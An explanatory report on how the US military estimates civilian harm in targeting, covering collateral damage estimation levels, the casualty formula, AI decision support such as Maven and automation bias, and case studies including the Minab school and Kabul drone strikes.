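# Estimating civilian harm when AI speeds up military targeting: casualty models, proportionality and automation bias

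## How does a military choose a target and count the civilians at risk?

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is how a military predicts, before a strike, the harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. When the risk calls for it, the procedure ends with a casualty estimate, which is the number of civilians planners expect the strike to kill or injure. A commander weighs the expected harm against the military value of the target. CDE is one part of targeting, the longer process in which staffs pick targets, match weapons to them and check the results. In recent wars the United States and Israel have reportedly used artificial intelligence for some of this work. The software can sort intelligence and propose targets far faster than a human staff, which raises the question of how well people can still check what they approve.

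Much of what the public knows about the process comes from American documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, divides it into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. The Joint Targeting School still teaches those phases, according to its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). Allied doctrine is similar. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) combine the American, NATO and Australian versions into one four-phase cycle in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs often return to earlier ones.

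### A planned strike, step by step

Suppose a US headquarters suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. Analysts first ask what the warehouse does for the enemy and what the enemy would lose without it. They study the supply network around it and judge how quickly the enemy could repair or replace it. Then they open an electronic folder for the intelligence, imagery, coordinates and legal notes. The warehouse is only a nomination until its folder meets a set standard, and then it moves to a list of candidate targets.

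Two checks can follow. One is vetting, an optional step in which intelligence agencies outside the headquarters examine whether the analysts have understood the building correctly. The agencies lack the capacity to vet every target, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise reserving vetting for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily mischaracterise or that may also serve civilians. A mislabelled building that looks routine may therefore get no outside review. Even when the agencies do vet a target, their answer does not bind the commander.

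During validation, a board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if a limit applies, such as a ban on using cluster munitions against it.

Staff also keep a no-strike list, a database of places such as schools and hospitals that forces may not attack unless their protected status changes. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for government lawyers, also includes housing, markets, power stations and any facility whose function is unknown in the no-strike categories. A building is therefore supposed to be protected when its function is unknown, but it loses that protection if it is confidently mislabelled.

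Next comes the weapon. Planners work out which munition, and how many, would do the intended damage, given the building's size, shape and hardness and the angle at which the weapon arrives. In the same phase they estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Staff reduced the method to five questions:

1. Can I positively identify the object?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within the weapon's effects range?
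3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

Positive identification here means "reasonable certainty", not proof, that the object is a lawful military target. Planners first try to avoid the harm, for example by using a delayed fuse or attacking from a different direction, and estimate casualties only for the risk that remains. They do this by multiplying an affected area by an assumed population density and a casualty factor. The briefing outlines a 40-hour training course that included four hours on software called the CDE Wizard, so computers had a part in the estimate well before the present AI systems.

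Commanders at every level should consult a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, during planning and execution, as legal review has no separate phase. The lawyer must be immediately available to advise commanders, who make the decisions.

The joint force commander usually decides on many targets at once. Planners compile a prioritised list, backed by files on each target's weapon options and projected collateral damage. They normally brief the commander with a summary of the plan, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the list. If the expected harm from striking a target exceeds the criteria set for the theatre of war, the target is referred to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that commanders must not rely on a casualty figure alone when deciding whether to authorise a strike or refer it upwards.

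The unit with the mission then plans its attack and confirms that the warehouse still matters, that its location is accurate and that it is still a lawful target. If it is no longer lawful to attack, the unit must cancel or suspend the attack. After the strike, staff assess the damage to the target, how the weapon performed and the collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again. This work includes post-strike assessment, which examines what the weapon hit and whom it harmed.

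### Targets that appear suddenly

US doctrine calls the process for planned strikes, such as one on a warehouse, deliberate targeting. It calls the quicker process, for targets such as a rocket launcher that may be gone in ten minutes, dynamic targeting. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three, crews and analysts detect something, establish what and where it is, and keep it under observation. Validation, weapon choice, the civilian-harm estimate and approval all have to fit into the fourth. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete all six steps with a much shortened approval.

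The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general diligence for planned and sudden targets, but they accept that staff may know a sudden target in less detail, provided the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. A commander may also accept more risk to civilians when a target poses an immediate danger; their manual gives the example of an enemy's weapons of mass destruction. To judge how many civilians are around, planners rely on pattern of life, the observation over time of who is present at a place and when. This observation cannot be hurried, so a crew with ten minutes to act can watch the place for ten minutes at most.

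Sudden targets may also be less of an exception than the manual implies. The retired brigadier general Odom writes in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that in large US Army exercises, divisions uniformly abandon their planned targets on the day and strike whatever they find. They do not track damage from planned and unplanned strikes separately, so they cannot tell which process produced a given result. If divisions fight as they train, they will carry out much of the sequence above in compressed form.

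### Three legal rules and two kinds of error

Three rules of the law of war apply to all these steps, and the manual states them as the United States understands them. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military objectives, and never at civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. What counts as "excessive" is a matter of judgement and is disputed. The rule on precautions requires a force to do what is feasible, before and during an attack, to verify its targets and reduce civilian harm.

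An attack can go wrong for civilians in two ways that public debate often confuses. If a warehouse believed to hold rockets turns out to hold grain, the force has struck the wrong target. If it does hold rockets but a displaced family has moved into the shed next door, the force has struck the right target but misjudged who was nearby. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these errors when they discuss faulty software, which may misidentify a civilian as a threat or give false information about the presence of civilians. Preventing the first error takes better and more current intelligence about the building, while preventing the second takes a longer look at its surroundings.

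A planner could follow every step of the method correctly and still miss the family in the shed. The Joint Staff acknowledged this gap, listing four things the estimate does not account for: weapon malfunctions, delivery errors, altered tactics, and civilians or civilian property passing through without the planners' knowledge.

The best-known recent case involved a school labelled as a military target. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that the dead included 123 children, according to Hindustan Times in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*; a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total at more than 150 people. The building had once belonged to a military compound. The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016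 and that satellite images showed public entrances and a painted sports field. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building a military target when the coding reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

At least one analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express), which also draws on Bloomberg. These details come from officials describing an internal Pentagon inquiry. The government had still not formally released any findings when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack more than 120 days later.

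An error like this also undermines the casualty estimate. Collateral damage means harm to people and objects other than the intended target. Once a database lists a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the people inside look like part of the target, so they can be left out of the civilian count no matter how carefully someone does the arithmetic.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

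An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations to people, who formally make the decision. It may describe a situation (for instance, by flagging relevant images), forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend an action such as adding a name to a target list. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Such a weapon doesn't have to contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

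An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person accepts its output and acts on it. That person is the safeguard, and how well it works depends on whether they can, and do, challenge the output.

The same equipment can fall into either category. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Its category therefore depends on its settings and its operators' orders.

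Whether AI tools merely support targeting decisions is disputed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the Iran war that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools could turn work of hours or even days into seconds, DefenseScoop reported. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating such tools as neutral aids. They argue, based on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, that the systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The two positions are not fully opposed, because a person can make every final decision and still choose only among options that software has put forward.

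### Where software acts and where a person signs

The 2018 manual already classed targeting automation as decision support, and urged commanders to automate steps where they could without relying on automation for expertise. The uses it describes, and those Blanchard and Bruun collect from several countries, fit the steps of a US strike as follows.

| Step | What software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
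| Proposing and identifying a target | Searches intelligence databases; AI tools reportedly suggest people whose behaviour resembles that of known suspects | Analysts nominate; the commander, usually through a board, validates |
| Choosing a weapon | Calculates pairings of weapon and target; one US company has advertised a chatbot for the purpose | Planners recommend |
| Estimating civilian harm | Helps staff apply the standard method; some commentators propose AI maps of critical infrastructure | Trained staff produce the estimate |
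| Approving | Sends the approved list to command systems | The joint force commander, or the Secretary of Defense or President for sensitive targets |
| Striking | Tracks targets; Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerts operators when a chosen person's phone is at a given place | A commander with the authority to engage gives the order |
| Assessing | Supports damage assessments and after-action reports | Staff report and recommend whether to strike again |

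The main American system in the Iran war was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence for planners. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that media reports credit Maven with helping to sustain the high rate of strikes. The Washington Post reported that it generated and prioritised targets. These reports do not establish that Maven decided on its own to attack the school in Minab, as The New Indian Express notes. People were still involved in the targeting process, and they were working from a faulty record.

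Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Officials told Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times, that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike became public, the company built new tools to re-review the intelligence behind targets and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed.

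## How is the expected number of civilian casualties calculated?

A trained American analyst can estimate casualties with a set of tables and a pocket calculator. The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B). The Joint Chiefs restricted it to official readers, but the Pentagon has since released it without the tables of weapon data, which are on a secret network.

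The 2015 text appears to be the latest version the public can read, so some of its details may be out of date. Defense Daily described the next version, 3160.01C, as classified, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024. However, the school still teaches the same five levels of analysis, in a five-day course.

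The method still rests on the five questions that the Joint Staff taught in 2009, from identifying the target to deciding whether the harm is excessive. The 2015 edition changed the first question from "Can I positively identify the object?" to whether anyone has established positive identification, because the Joint Chiefs regard that as mainly somebody else's job. If nobody has identified the target, the analyst must stop. Otherwise the analyst takes the identification as given, and the calculation that follows can't correct a mistake in it. The Joint Chiefs attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets.

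### How staff keep the no-strike list

Before estimating harm, the analyst has to know what stands near the target. Much of that information comes from the no-strike list, which US commands build from a national database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each facility in the database has an identification number, coordinates and a code for its function, such as 43410 for hospitals. The headquarters responsible for a region produces a first draft of its list by searching the database for the codes for protected facilities.

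The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected facilities into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams, plants that could release toxic chemicals, and sites that support astronauts. The other includes homes, markets, stadiums, power stations and grain stores.

People then correct and extend the draft. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks for wrong codes, duplicate entries and coordinates that point to a city centre instead of the building. Allies and other government departments report sites they know about, and the Joint Chiefs expect some reports to arrive by phone, fax or email. If a site is in danger, a command may add it at once and verify it later. Without a target list to set priorities, analysts cover the national capital first and towns of fewer than 20,000 people last, so coverage is likely to be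 least complete in small towns.

The regional commander approves the no-strike list, and staff must check every target against the latest version before an attack. If the enemy starts storing weapons in a school, staff keep the school's entry and add a second record with a "hostile" code. The regional commander or a delegate must take the school off the list before anyone may strike it. This step is not required if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the building.

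If the building shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, the command should work with intelligence analysts to remove its civilian record. They are supposed to keep the building under review, but anyone who looks it up in the meantime will find it listed only as a military site.

For a civilian building inside a military base, staff must instead assume a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise, and they must give the building its own outline and record. Under the 2015 rules, the school in Minab should have had its own record whether staff considered it part of the base or a neighbouring building.

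Commands should not base an estimate on imagery more than 90 days old, although the commander can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs add in a footnote that this limit creates no duty to update the database. An analyst could therefore see a photograph of a building taken last month alongside a database label that is ten years old.

### The effects radius and the hazard area

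The central measurement is the collateral effects radius, the distance from the aimpoint or target edge within which a weapon poses a risk to civilians or buildings above the accepted level. A joint technical group calculates these radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and rounds them up. The analyst marks the area within this distance of the aimpoint or the target's outline, called the collateral hazard area, and looks for civilians and civilian objects inside it.

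Each radius has to cover the reach of the warhead and also the chance that the weapon lands off target. That inaccuracy has two sources. Delivery error is how far the weapon lands from the point at which the crew aimed it, and target location error is how far the recorded coordinates are from the target's true position. The technical group expresses each as the distance that covers 90% of cases, and combines the two as a root sum square:

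total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

In an invented example, a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres. The total is less than their sum because the two errors often partly cancel. The formula is exact if the errors are independent and each follows a circular bell curve. The total depends mostly on the larger error, so a more accurate bomb helps little when the coordinates are poor. Halving the delivery error to 3 metres would reduce the total only to about 8.5 metres. Even with good data, one case in ten falls outside the 90% distance.

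Location error here means slightly wrong coordinates for the right building, not the choice of the wrong building.

For the first three levels of analysis, the radius ends where the chance of a serious wound falls below 10%. The Joint Chiefs define the person at risk as someone standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform, and a serious wound as one that needs treatment at a medical facility. Anyone beyond the radius is considered to be at acceptable risk. If ten people stood just outside it, each could face a risk of nearly 10%, so the expected number of serious wounds could approach one, and the analyst would still call the risk "low". The true expected number will usually be smaller, because the published radii are rounded up and already allow for error.

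### The five levels

At each level, the analyst draws a hazard area and looks for anything civilian inside it. If there is nothing, the analyst rates the estimate "low" and stops. Otherwise, the analyst rates it "high" and moves to the next level, which normally has a smaller radius because it puts tighter limits on the weapon.

| Level | Radius the analyst uses | Accepted risk | What a "low" call permits |
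|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | One radius large enough for almost any conventional US weapon | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to a person in the open | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | The largest radius for guided weapons, with separate figures for single warheads and cluster munitions | As level 1 | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | The radius for a particular warhead and fuze, or for a particular gun or aircraft | As level 1 | The chosen weapon and settings, or a guided warhead with a smaller radius |
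| 4. Refined analysis | The radius for a particular weapon, adjusted for guided bombs to the type of building nearby | Under 1% structural damage from blast | Normally a warhead that bursts underground or inside the target; no cluster munitions |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The level 3 or level 4 radius, with an estimate of the people inside | A casualty estimate no higher than the cut-off value | The planned weapon, sometimes only by day or only by night |

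For the suspected rocket warehouse, the level 1 analyst confirms that the building has been identified and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. The analyst also checks whether the building serves civilians as well as the enemy, and whether hitting it, or something close by, could release chemicals or cause a flood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this step the most important and complex. The level 1 circle is large and includes a shed and several houses, so the assessment is "high".

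At levels 2 to 4, analysts check whether another weapon or method would spare those buildings. Restricting the strike to guided bombs or choosing a particular warhead shrinks the circle. A delayed fuze shrinks it further, because the bomb explodes underground or inside the warehouse, where soil or walls absorb the fragments.

A bomb fuzed to explode underground throws debris out of its crater, while one fuzed to explode in the air does less damage to buildings but spreads its fragments in the pattern most dangerous to anyone outdoors. Besides changing the fuze, planners can move the aimpoint or have the aircraft approach from a different direction, since most of the lethal effects travel forward along the weapon's path. They may also count walls, other buildings and dense vegetation as shields. These restrictions make the mission harder or more dangerous for the crew, and the Joint Chiefs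 describe the method as balancing those risks against the risk to civilians.

Before level 4, the analyst assesses whether fragments would hit people standing in the open. At level 4, the analyst assumes civilians are indoors, where the main danger is that the building collapses on them. The threshold is therefore structural damage of less than 1%. The Joint Chiefs describe the 1% figure in one place as the extent of the damage and in another as its probability.

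They justify the assumption by saying that nobody can predict where passers-by will be. The assumption has limits even indoors, because how well a house stops fragments depends on its walls and windows. The Joint Chiefs also acknowledge that nobody has yet characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops have seen it become a significant hazard.

The result also depends on what the neighbouring buildings are made of. An analyst who treats every building as if it were as weak as the weakest one nearby will get a larger hazard area, and possibly a higher casualty estimate, than one who treats them all like the nearest building. The Joint Chiefs allow either approach, as well as a slower one that assesses each building separately, if the analyst is consistent and tells the commander the assumptions used.

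None of the first four levels produces a number of casualties. If the analyst's assessment of the warehouse ends at level 3, the commander sees "CDE 3 Low" with a warhead and perhaps a fuze setting. This means the analyst found nothing civilian inside a particular circle, not that anyone calculated that there would be no casualties.

### From floor space to people

The analyst reaches level 5 if civilian buildings or gathering places are still inside the circle after all this. Some targets go to level 5 whatever the earlier levels show, including any that serve both military and civilian purposes, such as a power station that supplies an army base and a town. The formula is:

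casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

To find the affected area, the analyst multiplies a building's length, width and number of floors, and then multiplies the result by the share of the building inside the radius, rounded to the nearest 5%. Population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, comes from a table for the country or region. The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the analyst expects to become casualties, and is either 1.0 or 0.25. The Joint Chiefs use "casualty" in the general military sense, so the estimate includes the injured as well as the dead.

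Suppose a house near the warehouse measures 60 by 40 feet and has two floors, giving it 4,800 square feet of floor space. Half of it lies inside the radius, so 2,400 square feet are affected. The real density tables are not public, so this example assumes 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 3 by day.

| | Casualty factor 1.0 | Casualty factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 2.4 × 8 = 19.2, rounded up to 20 | 4.8, rounded up to 5 |
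| Day | 2.4 × 3 = 7.2, rounded up to 8 | 1.8, rounded up to 2 |

The analyst compares these figures with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the casualty estimate above which a strike must go to a higher authority for approval. With an NCV of 10 and a casualty factor of 1.0, only the night figure exceeds the cut-off, so the analyst reports "CDE 5 Low" with the restriction "Day attack only". With a factor of 0.25, both figures are below the cut-off and the restriction no longer applies.

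"Low" in this report means that the estimate does not exceed the cut-off (NCV). The analyst in the first case expects eight civilian casualties from a daytime attack and still calls the result low. If the NCV were 5, the result would be "high" because the estimates for both day and night attacks would exceed it. The decision would then go to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it.

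The expected number of civilian casualties can depend heavily on the casualty factor. For a guided bomb with a delayed fuze, the factor for a neighbouring building is 1.0 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building is only within the outer half. For people in an outdoor gathering place, the factor is always 1.0.

Moving the aimpoint slightly can therefore change the estimate fourfold, even when it makes very little difference to the people inside the house. Suppose a bomb has a radius of 62 feet, a figure invented for this example, and the short side of the house faces the aimpoint from 30 feet away. The inner half of the radius extends 31 feet and just reaches the house, so the night estimate is 20. If the planner moves the aimpoint back two feet, the inner half no longer reaches the wall. The share of the house inside the full radius still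 rounds to 50%, and the estimate drops to 5.

#### Where the densities come from

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the population tables. For each type of building, such as a school, restaurant, hospital or village house, they give separate population densities for day, night and "episodic events" such as religious holidays. The Joint Chiefs of Staff base the figures on the maximum number of people who would normally be there, which pushes the estimate upwards. Commands may replace them with better local information, including pattern of life, but the refined estimate is valid only while someone keeps that information up to date.

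A table like this gives the usual density of people in each type of building. If a displaced family of six is living in the shed next to the warehouse, and the analyst has recorded the shed as storage, the estimate uses the density for storage. At a hypothetical density of 1 person per 1,000 square feet, a 300-square-foot shed adds 0.3 of a person to the estimate. The analyst might not count the shed at all. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to include every structure, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, but their examples of uninhabitable structures include roofless buildings and "dilapidated shacks", where people displaced by war might well shelter.

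#### People inside the target

When a target has both military and civilian uses, the analyst counts everyone in the affected part of the building as a civilian casualty, with a factor of 1.0, unless intelligence gives a more specific picture. This depends on someone having recognised the civilian use, because the worksheet has no line for the people inside a building recorded as purely military.

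The analyst adds human shields to the estimate individually, counting people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into staying near a target and anyone whose reasons for being there are unknown. The Joint Chiefs leave out voluntary shields because they regard them as taking part in the fighting. If the attack could release a toxic cloud or breach a dam, specialist agencies estimate the resulting casualties separately and the analyst adds them to the total.

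### Why the result is not a count

The Joint Chiefs say that staff must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", mainly because there is no precise way to predict how many civilians will be in a place, and the density tables are only as good as the knowledge of local habits behind them. They also warn that the weapon data vary and that estimates go out of date. They say analysts and commanders should not treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

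The estimate in this example depends heavily on its inputs, even when the arithmetic is correct. If relatives have moved in and the true night-time density is 12 instead of 8, the estimate rises from 20 to 29. If the analyst judges that a wall shields the house, the estimate falls to zero, because shielded buildings do not go on the worksheet.

Analysts must explain to commanders the assumptions and errors behind their measures to reduce the harm, either in speech or on the graphic that accompanies the estimate. However, the standard report has space for only one number by day, one by night and one for a special event, with no space for a range. A commander who reads only those numbers and sees an estimate of 20 casualties cannot tell whether 5 or 40 would have surprised the analyst.

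### What the method leaves out

The 2015 edition keeps the exclusions that the Joint Staff listed in 2009: weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, altered tactics and unforeseeable passers-by. But if intelligence indicates a football match, a parade or rush-hour traffic, the analyst must include those people at level 5. Whether a passer-by is counted therefore depends on what the staff know beforehand.

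The calculation also omits secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off ammunition or fuel at the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude them because nobody can measure or predict them consistently, and ask commanders to consider the extra risk. This is a serious gap for the rocket warehouse, because the rockets inside could cause much of the damage to the surrounding houses.

The published radii are based on rolling ground and soft soil. The true hazard distance can be significantly greater on flat, open ground, and hard soil, desert or jungle can also change it. Commanders are supposed to consider terrain alongside the estimate, but the tables contain no correction for it.

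The Joint Chiefs do not require this kind of estimate for tank guns, machine guns, or direct-fire guns and rockets of up to 105 mm on aircraft and helicopters. They reason that the danger from these weapons comes much more from where the rounds scatter than from each explosion. The law of war, including the proportionality rule, still applies to these attacks, but the crew and commander have no standard casualty figure to start from.

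### Quicker estimates in the field

Certified analysts in a headquarters carry out the full procedure. A shorter version, called field CDE, is available when a target may soon disappear. An aircrew member, a forward observer, or a joint terminal attack controller (who directs aircraft onto targets from the ground) usually makes this estimate. They normally give the result over the radio, and someone should write it down for later review.

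The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. They advise commanders who authorise it to ensure that the team uses the standard radii and that the approval chain includes at least one certified analyst. Level 4 is usually off limits because a crew in the air is unlikely to have the time and intelligence needed to describe the construction of every nearby building. The field team must therefore work mostly with the larger circles of the earlier levels, which allow a wider safety margin but do not help the team see who is inside them.

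Moving targets are harder to assess because the risk to civilians depends on how far the vehicle is from the nearest house when the bomb explodes, and the crew has to decide before then. One solution is for the analyst to draw the effects radius around each civilian building along the likely route instead of around the target. The call is "low" only if the crew can be reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside all those circles at impact.

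Staff still have a duty to estimate civilian casualties when time is short. However, the Joint Chiefs say that staff should not use the procedure as the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and that it does not restrict a commander's right of self-defence when troops are under attack.

### How far allies share the method

France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents the French method as support for a decision, not as a restrictive framework. French and American analysts also train from the same material. The Joint Targeting School lists France's national targeting centre among the users of its courseware, along with schools in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain. They may change the welcome briefing and the lesson codes, but otherwise teach the lessons and exercises as the Americans wrote them.

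A French analyst and an American one should therefore go through the same five levels and, given the same building and density table, arrive at about the same number. But in the American system the cut-off value comes from the rules of engagement for a particular operation, which analysts learn after the shared course, in the headquarters where they work. So two allies could agree that a strike would probably cause eight casualties and still need permission from different people to carry it out.

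## How close do the estimates come to the number of civilians killed?

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote to their 2015 instruction that misidentified targets cause most collateral damage incidents. They base this on feedback from operations and give no figures. A better model of the explosion would not prevent such errors, because the calculation assumes the target was identified correctly.

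Nobody can say how far the estimates usually are from the real toll, because the US military has not tested them. A Joint Staff study, co-written by the analyst Larry Lewis, called for such a test in 2010. *Civilian Casualties*, which Lewis and a co-author published in Just Security in 2018, repeated the call and noted that nobody had ever calibrated the process against real outcomes. Lewis told Defense Daily in January 2021 that the work still had no champion in the Pentagon and no dedicated resources. Nobody seems to have published a test since. The available evidence consists of individual strikes, two large reviews of military records, and rival counts of the dead.

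### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and roughly 170 Afghans near Kabul airport. Three days later US forces were trying to stop another attack. Romo (2021) reported for NPR that as many as six Reaper drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours, and that the military had collected more than 60 pieces of intelligence suggesting an attack was imminent. Staff judged the car was the threat, and a drone fired a Hellfire missile at it in a courtyard in a crowded neighbourhood.

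The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of an American aid organisation. The supposed explosives in the boot were most likely water bottles, according to *Pentagon acknowledges Aug 29 drone strike in Afghanistan was a tragic mistake* (Schmitt, 2021). The missile killed ten civilians. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians, named them as Ahmadi, his children Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), his cousin Naser (30), and five younger children: Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2).

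The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. According to The Intercept's (2021) account of the findings, picking up a laptop bag and driving a very common model of car were enough to feed the suspicion. Said also found that the strike team had failed to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The team therefore made both errors possible in this kind of attack, choosing the wrong target and missing a bystander. Said found no criminal negligence.

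Eight hours of surveillance did not help, because the analysts were watching the car for signs of a bomb. Central Command made the same mistake in its first assessment after the strike, announcing that "significant secondary explosions" showed the car had held a large amount of explosive. The second blast probably came from a propane or gas tank. Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that Central Command knew of possible civilian casualties within hours of the strike. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous".

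Gnych and Purkiss (2021), writing for Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, noted that the military admitted its mistake on 17 September, after The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN had each investigated. The Times later had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Few strikes get this much scrutiny, but this one hit Kabul, a capital full of journalists, when the Americans were about to leave.

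### How often is the target wrong?

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, is the largest public attempt to sort such errors by cause. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Military reviewers had accepted 216 of the allegations as credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses, and they checked deaths against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

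| Cause | Share of cases in the military's files | Share of cases at the sites visited | Share of deaths and injuries at those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for the enemy | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Civilians present but undetected | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

The last column adds up to more than 100%, so some incidents must fall under both causes.

These figures do not support the Joint Chiefs' footnote, since misidentification explains a minority of cases in both samples. But the military's files probably understate misidentification. Lewis and a colleague predicted this in a dissenting note to a 2018 Joint Chiefs study, reasoning that with few troops on the ground, nobody goes to find out who the dead were. The fourfold gap between the files and the site visits fits that prediction.

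The two causes, failing to detect civilians and choosing the wrong target, are also hard to separate. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed three "staging areas" of the Islamic State group (ISIS) at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, confident that 85 fighters and no civilians were there. Their own investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Khan went to Tokhar in December 2018, recorded the names of the dead in each of four houses and counted more than 120. Khan treats the case as a failure to detect civilians, but the villagers said there was no sign that ISIS had been near the houses. If they are right, the force had also chosen the wrong target.

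About 200 villagers had been sheltering in those four houses, an average of 50 in each. The invented density in the earlier example, 8 people per 1,000 square feet, would put 12 people in a house of 1,500 square feet. Families under bombardment crowd together, often indoors where drones cannot see them, so a density table based on ordinary life can be badly wrong in a war even when the analyst uses it correctly.

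Analysts could correct the table by watching for longer, but they often had little footage. Some video checks for civilians near a target, called "collateral scans", lasted only 11 seconds. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the crew fired. The method does not count unforeseen passers-by, and officers tended to describe these deaths as unavoidable. Khan argues that a wider camera view or another drone might have prevented many of them.

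Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told Khan that confirmation bias was "a real concern" and cited Kabul. He also said that ISIS fighters based themselves among civilians and used them as human shields, which made targeting much harder. In a separate study of the battle for Raqqa, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, also blamed conditions on the ground and poor intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). RAND stressed that it was not accusing the coalition of breaking the law of war.

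### Strikes that can be compared with what planners expected

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 558-pound bomb on a building in West Mosul to kill two snipers within 65 metres of Iraqi troops. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Defense Daily reports that staff skipped even an informal estimate of civilian harm because the threat was immediate and their pattern-of-life analysis suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside.

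The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, found that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would have refused permission if he had. John Emery, a scholar who has written on the ethics of casualty estimates, told Defense Daily that the harm was foreseeable and that failing to do a proper estimate was negligent. On either account, nobody used the formula in Mosul, so the deaths there did not result from an error in it.

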